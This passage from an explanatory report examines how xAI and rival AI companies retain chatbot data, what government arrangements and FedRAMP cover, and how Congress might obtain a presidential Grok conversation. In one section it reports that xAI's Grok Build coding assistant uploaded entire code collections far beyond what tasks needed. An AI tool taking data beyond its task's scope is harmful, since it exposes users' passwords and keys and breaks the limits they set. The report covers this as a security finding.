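If the aide deletes the conversation, it disappears from the app, but xAI may take up to 30 days to remove it from its systems. xAI may keep the conversation longer for safety, security or legal reasons, or keep a version that it has separated from the account. Even without the aide's name, a question that ends "if we captured Maduro" might still reveal where it came from.

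### Four ways to run the same chatbot

The table's rows for consumer and business accounts give xAI's current published terms. The other two rows describe what a government customer could expect, but the details would be in its contract.

| Arrangement | Storage by the company | Use for training | Access by company staff | Audit log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer account | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Yes, unless the user opts out | Authorized staff, including to improve the product | Only the user's own chat history |
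| Business account | Up to 30 days, or no more than an hour with zero data retention | Not by default | Authorized staff, for example to investigate misuse | Available to the customer's administrators |
| Government cloud service | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract, but usually no | Restricted and logged | Available to the agency |
| Model inside a government network | None, if the company has no access | None, unless the government supplies the data | None, unless the company helps run the system | Held by the government |

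Consumer accounts give xAI the most freedom. Users own their prompts and outputs, but they grant the company a permanent license to copy, publish and use them "for any purpose". Such broad licenses are common, and the right to publish a chat does not mean that xAI intends to. Users also promise that they have the rights to what they submit. An aide asking about official business arguably cannot promise that, because the material belongs to the United States under the Presidential Records Act.

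In April, xAI's consumer terms allowed "a limited number" of authorized employees to review conversations. In October, the company removed the phrase "a limited number." It may only have been simplifying the sentence, but the terms no longer commit xAI to keeping that number small.

Grok users can turn off training in the settings, or use Private Chat, which keeps a conversation out of training and deletes it within 30 days. If they use Grok without logging in, xAI takes full rights to train on what they type wherever the law allows. X's terms apply instead when people use Grok inside X. Outsiders can't easily check what happens to the data after that. The *xAI Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a university center that studies large AI models, gives the company zero for disclosing the main sources of product usage data it trains on.

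Business customers get better terms. Under the enterprise edition of SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), the company deletes prompts and outputs within 30 days after a session ends, unless the law, a safety investigation or the customer's own agreement requires otherwise. It does not train on them by default, but it sometimes offers free credits to customers who allow training, according to its *Enterprise FAQs*.

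Under the strictest setting, zero data retention, xAI deletes the text once it has delivered the answer or an hour after the model finishes, whichever comes first, and keeps no backup. The setting is available for programs that send questions to Grok through its API. According to SpaceXSI's *Security* page, administrators can still see events such as the creation of a new access key, but not what anyone asked.

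According to the page, the ordinary API also does not guarantee that a prompt will be processed in any particular country. Customers who want processing in the United States must use a separate address, which costs 10 percent more. Even then, the guarantee does not cover uploaded files or the tools that Grok runs on xAI's servers. A White House office buying the standard business product could easily miss these limits.

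SpaceXSI advertises controlled environments for government customers, including versions for classified work, with audit logs, access controls and a choice of where to keep data. The advertising does not show which of these a particular customer has bought or switched on.

xAI's main competitors draw a similar line between consumers and businesses:

- **OpenAI** removes deleted consumer chats within 30 days, with exceptions for legal and security reasons (OpenAI). The legal exception can be large. In 2025 a court hearing The New York Times' copyright lawsuit ordered the company to keep chats that users had deleted. OpenAI trains on business data only if the customer opts in, and some customers can hold their own encryption keys, according to OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*.
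- **Anthropic** has for some time deleted business customers' prompts within 30 days by default, as described in Anthropic's *Data input controls and audit*. But when it released its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in 2026, it began keeping prompts to those models for 30 days for safety work, even for some customers with zero-retention agreements, Axios reported. It has since promised to let business customers store that data on servers of their choice.
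- **Google** trains on consumer chats by default. In 2025 it warned Gemini users not to enter anything confidential, because human reviewers might read it, and it could keep reviewed chats for up to three years. It promised businesses using Gemini in its Workspace products that it would not train on their data without permission.

Anthropic's change is a warning for the White House, because a customer that negotiates immediate deletion may still face different conditions on the company's newest model.

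### What FedRAMP tests

FedRAMP authorization gives an agency evidence that a cloud service protects data competently. Assessors check things such as encryption, limits on employee access, logging, fixes for known flaws and the response to a break-in. OpenAI got its Moderate authorization through FedRAMP 20x, a faster route that GSA announced in March 2025. FedRAMP 20x relies more on automated checks and continuing evidence of how a company runs its service, and less on extensive documentation.

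An authorization covers particular products. OpenAI's covers ChatGPT Enterprise and the company's API, but not an official's personal ChatGPT account. Some features may be missing from the government version until OpenAI adds them to the authorization. The customer remains responsible for some security tasks, such as closing the accounts of people who leave, and each agency still has to decide whether the service is safe enough for its purposes.

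FedRAMP leaves much of what Raskin and Garcia asked about to the contract. An assessor can check that only approved employees can open stored prompts, but the contract determines the reasons employees may do so. The contract also has to specify how long the company keeps prompts, whether it can train on them, whether the government receives complete logs, and whether the company must warn the government when someone subpoenas the prompts. A company could pass the assessment and still store every prompt for a year if its customer had agreed to that.

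xAI has promised progress on this. Its 2025 agreement with GSA offered agencies a path to a FedRAMP-authorized version of Grok. The Department of Agriculture, which is sponsoring xAI's application, may not have much experience of the product, though. Three of the department's IT professionals told Reuters that they were not aware of anyone there using Grok, according to The Star's *Exclusive-Grok falls flat in Washington, undercutting SpaceX's AI growth story* (2026).

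Classified information needs a separate approval, so even if xAI obtained FedRAMP High, an aide could not lawfully paste a secret military plan into that version of Grok.

### The question about Venezuela under each arrangement

The aide's eight-word question contains no classified facts, and many people probably asked chatbots something similar while American missiles were hitting Venezuelan boats. It is sensitive because, coming from a White House login, it suggests that someone near the President is considering an operation to seize Maduro and is worried about the public reaction. The word "we" makes this fairly clear. The time and the phone's network address could help confirm that the question came from the White House, and a follow-up about the Venezuelan army would reveal still more.

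A question from mid-December 2025 can illustrate how xAI's present terms would apply. American forces captured Maduro on January 3, 2026, and Raskin and Garcia wrote their letter almost ten months later.

**On a consumer account**, the question would still be in the chat history on January 3 unless someone had deleted it. Even if someone had, xAI would have had up to 30 days to remove it, so a copy could have existed throughout the final preparations. The conversation might well still have been there on October 28. But xAI can now delete accounts inactive for more than 120 days, so an account set up for one meeting might be deleted.

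**On a business account**, xAI could also have held a copy on the day of the raid, because its 30-day limit allowed it to keep anything from December 4 onward. But by October it would normally have deleted the question, and the preservation request would have come about nine months too late unless the White House had saved its own copy. With zero data retention, xAI would have deleted its copy within about an hour.

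A business customer can also hide which of its users is asking. xAI recommends that companies label each user with a meaningless code rather than a name or email address. If the White House did this, xAI could tell that one person had asked about both Maduro and the army, but not whether that person was the President or an intern. This only helps a little, because xAI would still know which customer sent the questions.

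On a government cloud service, what xAI could see would depend largely on the contract's retention clause. The government could require zero retention, American staff and a log of everyone who opened a stored prompt, but xAI's server would still have to process the text of the question to answer it.

A question to a model running inside a government network need never reach xAI. Government administrators could still read it, and xAI might have some access if its engineers maintained the system. Basenor's *Pentagon Deploys xAI's Grok for Government to 1.7M Users*, a company blog post and a weak source, says the Pentagon's Grok runs through a secure system that SpaceX controls. If that is right, the Pentagon has moved its data away from the ordinary Grok service but still depends on Musk's SpaceX to keep it private.

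Each company that handles a prompt adds people who might misuse it, and the government has less control over them than over its own staff. Keeping xAI out would still not prevent every leak. The soldier charged with betting on Maduro's removal allegedly got his information through his government work.

Under these terms, the least secure arrangement was the most likely to have preserved the conversation for Raskin and Garcia. A business account with strict deletion would have protected the question better in December, but the company would have had no record of it in October.

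### Deleting prompts and keeping them as records

Security staff usually want a company to delete prompts quickly, because nobody can steal, leak or subpoena a deleted copy, but archivists want a complete copy kept for decades. The White House cannot satisfy both if it relies on the company's copy.

xAI is blunt about this in its enterprise terms. A customer who chooses zero data retention is solely responsible for keeping any copies that the law requires, and xAI cannot recover deleted text even under a subpoena. The company advises most customers not to use the setting at all. A White House that turned it on for good security reasons, without arranging to save conversations itself, would be destroying presidential records automatically.

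The government should keep the log. White House staff could reach chatbots through a government server that records each prompt before passing it to the company and each output before showing it to the user. Under zero data retention, the company would delete its copy, while the government kept a permanent one. xAI customers who want a continuing conversation under zero retention already have to do something similar, since their own software has to store the earlier messages.

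A good log would also include the time, the user, any attached files and the exact version of the model, so that investigators could later test that version for bias. xAI labels every API response to show whether zero retention is on, so the server could also check the label and raise an alarm if the setting changed. The label doesn't prove that xAI has deleted anything, though.

This arrangement would spare aides from judging whether to save each conversation. The National Archives tells agencies to keep AI use as a record if they rely on it in decisions or official business, or build it into an agency system, but it lets them decide when use for personal convenience becomes official work. Wilkinson calls this a gray area. An aide in a hurry will probably decide that nothing needs saving, but a log keeps everything so that it can be sorted later.

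The main drawback is that a searchable file of the President's questions would be extremely valuable to a foreign intelligence service. The White House would have to encrypt it with its own keys, limit who could open it and keep classified conversations on a separate system. It would also have to persuade people to use the official route. Aides who feared that the log would embarrass them might use their own phones instead, as might the President, and a log on a government server would not include those conversations or any on Musk's phone.

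### Documented exposures of chatbot data

No public evidence shows that anyone at xAI or any other AI company has misused a White House prompt. But chatbot data has leaked in other ways, usually without a break-in.

In August 2025 Forbes reported that Google had indexed more than 370,000 Grok conversations. When users pressed a "share" button to send someone a chat, it created a web page that search engines could find. xAI had told consumers in May that search engines might index links if users posted them publicly, but many people evidently thought they were sharing with one person. An aide who shared a draft with a colleague this way could have made it available to anyone through a search engine.

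The head of the US cyber defense agency made a different mistake by uploading files to the public version of ChatGPT. Antipov links these uploads to the lawmakers' worries about the White House. Politico, which broke the story in January 2026, reported that the files were contracting documents marked for official use only and that none was classified. The agency's security software flagged the uploads in the summer of 2025. This is mildly encouraging because it shows that monitoring can catch an official using the wrong chatbot on a government network, although this official was in charge of protecting those networks.

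In July 2026 a security researcher found that Grok Build, xAI's coding assistant, was uploading entire collections of customers' code. In one test, the tool sent 5.1 gigabytes for a task that needed 192 kilobytes, roughly 26,000 times as much. The files could have included passwords and access keys. The uploads appeared to stop soon after the researcher published the findings. Users had not installed an update, so xAI had apparently changed something on its servers.

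This case is the most relevant to a White House contract because the users had not been careless. They gave the tool a small job, and it uploaded far more data than the job required. xAI said it never kept data from customers with zero-retention agreements, and Musk promised to delete everything other users had uploaded. Axios reported that it was unclear how many people the uploads had affected, whether anyone had looked at the files, or how customers could check that the files had been deleted.

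## What followed: the White House reply, the election and the November 11 deadline

The only known White House reply to Raskin and Garcia is one sentence from an unnamed official to Politico, as quoted by Kimmins: "The White House preserves all required records in accordance with the law." The official did not mention Grok, the briefing or the contracts.

### What "required" could mean

The meaning of the official's apparent yes depends on what the law requires, which the administration disputes. If the official meant Judge Bates's order, White House staff had to follow the Presidential Records Act during the appeal, and the Act would cover many of their chatbot conversations. But the order does not bind Trump, and the Justice Department maintains that the Act is void. On that view, Trump could delete every exchange with Grok and the official's statement could still be true.

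The official might also have accepted the Act but doubted that it covers chatbots. In the letter posted by House Judiciary Democrats (2026), the lawmakers call official prompts and outputs "the sole property of the United States", a claim the official neither agreed nor disagreed with.

The reply looks weaker because Trump reportedly questioned Grok in December 2025, about four months before the Office of Legal Counsel declared the Act unconstitutional. If anyone had a transcript that counted as a presidential record, the White House should have saved it under its ordinary rules. The official did not say whether anyone had saved one. The official could have given a clear answer just as briefly by saying that the White House saves all official chatbot conversations, including the President's.

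The official also did not deny that the session took place, though a denial would have been the easiest way to embarrass the lawmakers. This supports TIME's account only slightly, because White House officials often decline to discuss the President's private meetings.

Kimmins wrote that The Daily Beast had asked Musk for comment, but neither Musk nor xAI is known to have replied publicly to the letter. No Republican response is known either. Comer and Jordan, who chaired the two committees, could have turned the request into a formal demand, but there is no sign that they considered it.

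### Why the request was not binding

Congress's power to investigate belongs to the House and the Senate, which delegate it to their committees. Neither the Judiciary Committee nor the Oversight Committee had voted to investigate Trump's use of chatbots.

The executive branch's formal position, which the Office of Legal Counsel set out in May 2017, is that individual members of Congress, including ranking members, have no authority to conduct oversight unless their chamber or a committee delegates it to them. They may ask for information, but the executive branch can choose whether to answer.

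Charles Grassley, the Republican who then chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, told Trump that this was nonsense and asked him to withdraw the opinion. He argued that every member of Congress votes on laws and budgets and needs information to do so. As a chairman, Grassley did not need the power he was defending. The Office of Legal Counsel softened its tone in 2019, advising agencies to give individual members' requests sympathetic consideration, but it still held that agencies do not have to comply.

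Grassley was probably right about good government, and the office was probably right that a court would not enforce a letter from two members. Neither opinion prevented Trump from giving the briefing. The White House could have sent a lawyer for an hour to explain its retention rules without conceding anything about the Act.

The Democrats had one stronger option, a 1928 law that lets any seven members of what is now the House Oversight Committee request information from an executive agency on matters within the committee's work. The law does not cover the President and probably does not cover the White House Office, but it does cover GSA. Garcia and six colleagues could therefore have asked GSA for its agreements with xAI, including any that covered the White House.

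It is unclear whether a court would make an agency comply. Democrats sued GSA under the same law for records about Trump's Washington hotel, and in 2020 the D.C. Circuit let the case proceed. The Democrats dropped the suit in 2023 after the Supreme Court agreed to hear it, and the justices then vacated the D.C. Circuit's decision.

### From the election to the deadline

Democrats won the House and Senate in the November 3 election, so Raskin and Garcia could expect subpoena power in January. As the results came in, Garcia told Trump officials to "lawyer up".

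On November 7 Trump accused Democrats of extortion and ordered the Justice Department to investigate them. Silverman (2026), in *Blanche Responds to Trump’s Call to Investigate Democrats Over ‘Lawfare’*, reports that he was reacting partly to Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan, who had said in October that she wanted the prospect of legal trouble to deter young people from joining his administration.

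Attorney General Todd Blanche responded for the department on CNN the next day. The Senate had confirmed him in August by 50 votes to 49, according to Roll Call's *Todd Blanche confirmed by Senate as attorney general* (2026). Blanche said that "there could be" a crime to investigate if Democrats' language became threatening. He announced no investigation and, when pressed, did not identify a law that anyone had broken.

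White House Counsel Will Scharf, who now held the job David Warrington had in the spring, then wrote to Garcia. His letter is dated Monday, November 9, but PBS News' *Read the letter the White House’s top lawyer sent Rep. Garcia* (2026) says he sent it on Wednesday, November 11, the day it became widely known. Scharf warned that threats meant to deter people from public service, or legal demands meant only to frighten them, "may cross the line into blatant criminality". NPR's *House Democrat warns 13 Trump allies to save their records* (2026) says he also told Garcia the administration was "monitoring" what Democrats in Congress said.

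Scharf's legal argument appears most fully in *White House Counsel Shreds Robert Garcia’s ‘Lawyer Up’ Campaign as ‘Blatant Criminality’* (Barth, 2026), an article openly hostile to Garcia that quotes the letter at length. Scharf relied on *Watkins v. United States*, a 1957 case in which the Supreme Court said that Congress may not investigate people only to punish them or to promote the investigators. To support this argument, he quoted one Democrat who had promised to "toss" subpoenas "like candy" and another who wanted a Cabinet official to "squirm".

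The rule exists, but it helps Scharf less than he suggested, because the Court also said in *Watkins* that bad motives alone do not invalidate an investigation that serves a legislative purpose. A lawmaker who dislikes Trump may still need to know whether the records law works. NPR reports that legal experts broadly rejected the idea that overzealous oversight could be a crime.

The published extracts from Scharf's letter do not mention AI, Grok or the request for a briefing. He was answering Garcia's broader threats, so the letter should not be read as a refusal of that request. But it shows how the White House was treating Garcia two days before the deadline, and it would be surprising if the same office was then arranging a briefing on data retention.

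Garcia spoke to reporters outside the Capitol on November 11, the day the briefing was due. According to the Associated Press's *White House confronts Long Beach congressman over planned probes, claiming possible 'criminality'* (2026), he said Trump was "clearly hiding something" and that Democrats would not be intimidated. The remarks quoted in the article are about Scharf's letter, not chatbots. Comer called Garcia's "lawyer up" comments "bad taste" but accepted that Democrats had won and that "it's going to be his committee".

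As of early December 2026, no public record showed whether the White House had given the briefing, refused it or left the request unanswered. The lawmakers had asked for a closed-door session, so it could have taken place without an announcement.

Blanche was more conciliatory that week, saying in Missouri that Congress has always had oversight authority and that the government works with it to answer questions "whether it's through subpoenas or letters". Ignoring a letter from the next chairmen of two committees is hard to reconcile with those remarks, but he was speaking mainly for the Justice Department and made no promise about this letter.

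Another official in his department, Aaron Reitz, the Trump-appointed US attorney in southern Texas, wrote to Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut on November 11, telling him to preserve records relevant to his own investigations. The letter came two weeks after Democrats had told Trump to keep his records. Blumenthal, a Democrat, was in line to lead a Senate investigative panel and had written to donors to Trump's new White House ballroom.

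### Garcia's letters of November 18

A week after the deadline, Garcia sent preservation letters to people close to Trump. There were 12, according to House Oversight Democrats' *Incoming Oversight Chairman Robert Garcia Launches Document Preservation Letters* (2026), while NPR's headline counts 13 recipients. He grouped them under four subjects:

- **The Trump family's business dealings.** Donald Trump Jr. and Eric Trump received letters about their stakes in World Liberty Financial, the family's cryptocurrency company. Jared Kushner, the President's son-in-law, received one about his investment firm, and Kimberly Guilfoyle, a former ambassador to Greece, one about alleged pay-to-play schemes.
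- **Corporate corruption.** Catherine Townsend, who runs the Trust for the National Mall, received a letter about private donations for the ballroom.
- **The Department of Homeland Security.** Its former secretary, Kristi Noem, and her adviser Corey Lewandowski received letters, as did Stephen Miller, who had become White House chief of staff.
- **The Jeffrey Epstein files.** Vice President Vance received a letter about reported meetings in the White House Situation Room on how to handle the files.

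Allen (2026), in *House Dems prepare for broad Trump family probe*, also names Blanche and Miller's predecessor, Susie Wiles, as recipients.

AI is not one of the four subjects, and neither Garcia's announcement nor the press accounts mention chatbot records. The closest link to AI is Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that run AI models. Garcia's office described Nvidia as a top donor to the ballroom and said it had allegedly received favorable treatment from regulators. Allen does not name Musk among the recipients.

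The letters could still protect some chatbot conversations. Garcia asked for "all records, communications, and information" related to the planned investigations. If Miller had asked ChatGPT to draft an immigration order, the request would arguably cover that exchange, although Garcia did not say so. A question to Grok about Venezuela would not fit any of the four subjects.

Garcia may have thought that the October letter already covered chatbots, but his earlier plans also suggest that chatbots were not a priority. In a June interview for *Democrats Vow 'Day One’ Epstein Hearings if They Flip House* (Neukam, 2026), he promised to subpoena Blanche and others on "day one" and listed Epstein, the Trump family, Homeland Security and vaccine programs. The Grok session would have to compete with all of these for the committee's limited staff and hearing time.

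The White House's response to the November letters was no more specific. Its spokeswoman, Lauren Bis, said Trump would work with anyone, but that Democrats who pursued "sham investigations" were choosing to work against the American people.

### What Democrats can do from January 2027

A House committee can subpoena documents and witnesses, and committees usually let their chair do so without a vote. Once the new House organizes, Raskin and Garcia will probably be able to demand much of what they could only request in October, though how much they get will depend on whom they ask.

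| Source | Useful material | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| GSA and other agencies | Contracts, licenses and security reviews | Slow or heavily redacted answers |
| White House staff | Retention rules, training material and chatbot logs | Executive privilege, and a claim that senior aides need not testify |
| xAI | The transcript, account details and the version of Grok | Deletion, privacy law or a lawsuit by Trump |
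| Musk | Testimony about whose device and account Trump used | A claim that conversations in the Oval Office are confidential |
| Trump | Any copy he kept, and his own account | Executive privilege, and courts' reluctance to order a President to do anything |

The contracts are the obvious place to start, though they would not show what Trump asked. GSA has no good reason to withhold them from a committee that oversees federal purchasing, and companies can ask the committee to keep prices and trade secrets confidential.

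xAI could be the fastest route to the transcript, if it still has one. But data disappears while the lawmakers wait, and xAI's access logs from the session may expire before Democrats have subpoena power.

A federal privacy law could also hinder a congressional subpoena to xAI. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts what companies that store or carry the public's communications may disclose. Its exceptions include police warrants and the customer's consent, but none plainly covers a subpoena from Congress. Courts have not settled whether the law applies to chatbot conversations. xAI could say that it wants to help but that the law forbids it, and this might be true. If the account was Musk's, he could probably remove the problem by consenting to the disclosure.

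#### Executive privilege

Executive privilege lets a President keep some official communications secret, mainly so that advisers can speak freely, but it is not absolute. In 1974 the Supreme Court ordered Nixon to give his tapes to a criminal court. That same year, the D.C. Circuit refused to make him give some of them to a Senate committee because the committee had not shown that they were "demonstrably critical" to its work, which is a hard test for lawmakers to pass.

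How the privilege applies to Grok is uncertain. Promising a chatbot confidentiality does not make it more honest, so the usual reason for protecting advice makes little sense for Grok's answers. Trump's questions, however, could reveal what he was considering and what worried him, much as a conversation with an aide would.

Musk's presence weakens the claim somewhat, because he no longer worked for the government and a President who talks in front of an outsider gives up some secrecy. The administration would reply that Presidents also need frank advice from people outside government, an argument that is more convincing for Musk than for his app.

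Most of the topics in the October request have little to do with the President's deliberations. For example, a training slide that tells aides not to paste secrets into ChatGPT would not reveal his deliberations about Venezuela. The White House might still claim privilege over the slide, but a judge would probably find that claim unpersuasive.

#### The *Mazars* test

Different rules apply to a President's personal papers. In 2019 House committees subpoenaed Trump's accounting firm, Mazars, and two banks for his financial records. He sued to stop the companies from complying. The Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that Congress can obtain such papers, but told judges to weigh several things before allowing it. Applied to a subpoena to xAI for the December session, they would give a mixed result:

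- **Whether Congress really needs the President's papers.** This favors Trump. A committee could write a good law on AI records after reading contracts and policies, without knowing what he asked Grok.
- **Whether the subpoena is broader than necessary.** This would depend on the drafting. A request for one session on a known date is easier to defend than a request for everything Trump has ever typed into a chatbot.
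- **How well Congress has explained its legislative purpose.** Raskin and Garcia could point to possible changes to the Presidential Records Act, such as naming prompts and outputs in its definition. They would do better with a draft bill than with another paragraph about a "Hitler-friendly chatbot".
- **The burden on the President.** This favors Congress, since xAI would do the searching. But the Court also worried that rival politicians might use subpoenas to harass a President, and Scharf has already been collecting quotations for that argument.

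The administration's claim that official papers belong to the President personally complicates its position here. In *Mazars*, the Court applied a less demanding test than "demonstrably critical" because Trump's financial records were private and he had not claimed privilege over them. Trump's lawyers would therefore want to argue that the Grok transcript is both his property and a confidential record of his official work. These claims are compatible in principle, because privilege depends on a document's contents and not on who owns it, but they would sound strange together.

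#### Enforcement and delay

If someone defies a subpoena, the House can hold them in contempt and ask the Justice Department to prosecute. The department has long refused to prosecute officials who withhold material under a presidential claim of privilege. Blanche, who is a target of Garcia's inquiries, would decide whether to prosecute in 2027.

The House can also sue. Administrations of both parties have argued that a President's closest aides cannot be forced to testify to Congress. Judge Bates rejected that argument in 2008, in a case about a former White House counsel, but the executive branch never agreed with him.

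Democrats also have an option in the Senate. A federal statute lets the Senate ask a court to enforce its subpoenas against private parties, though not against federal officials acting in their official capacity. A Senate panel might therefore find it easier than Garcia would to enforce a subpoena against xAI in court, though the privacy law could still protect the transcript.

Most of these disputes start with a committee asking for everything and the White House offering nothing, and end in a deal for some documents and a private briefing. A subpoena fight might therefore produce roughly the closed-door session that Raskin and Garcia requested in October.

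A court fight could easily outlast the new House. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Trump's former White House counsel Don McGahn in April 2019 and did not question him until June 2021, after Joe Biden had taken office. The *Mazars* dispute took almost three and a half years to settle. A subpoena lapses when the House that issued it ends, so one issued in February 2027 would expire in January 2029 unless the next House renewed it. At the pace of the McGahn case, the House would get its answer in the spring of 2029, after Trump had left office.
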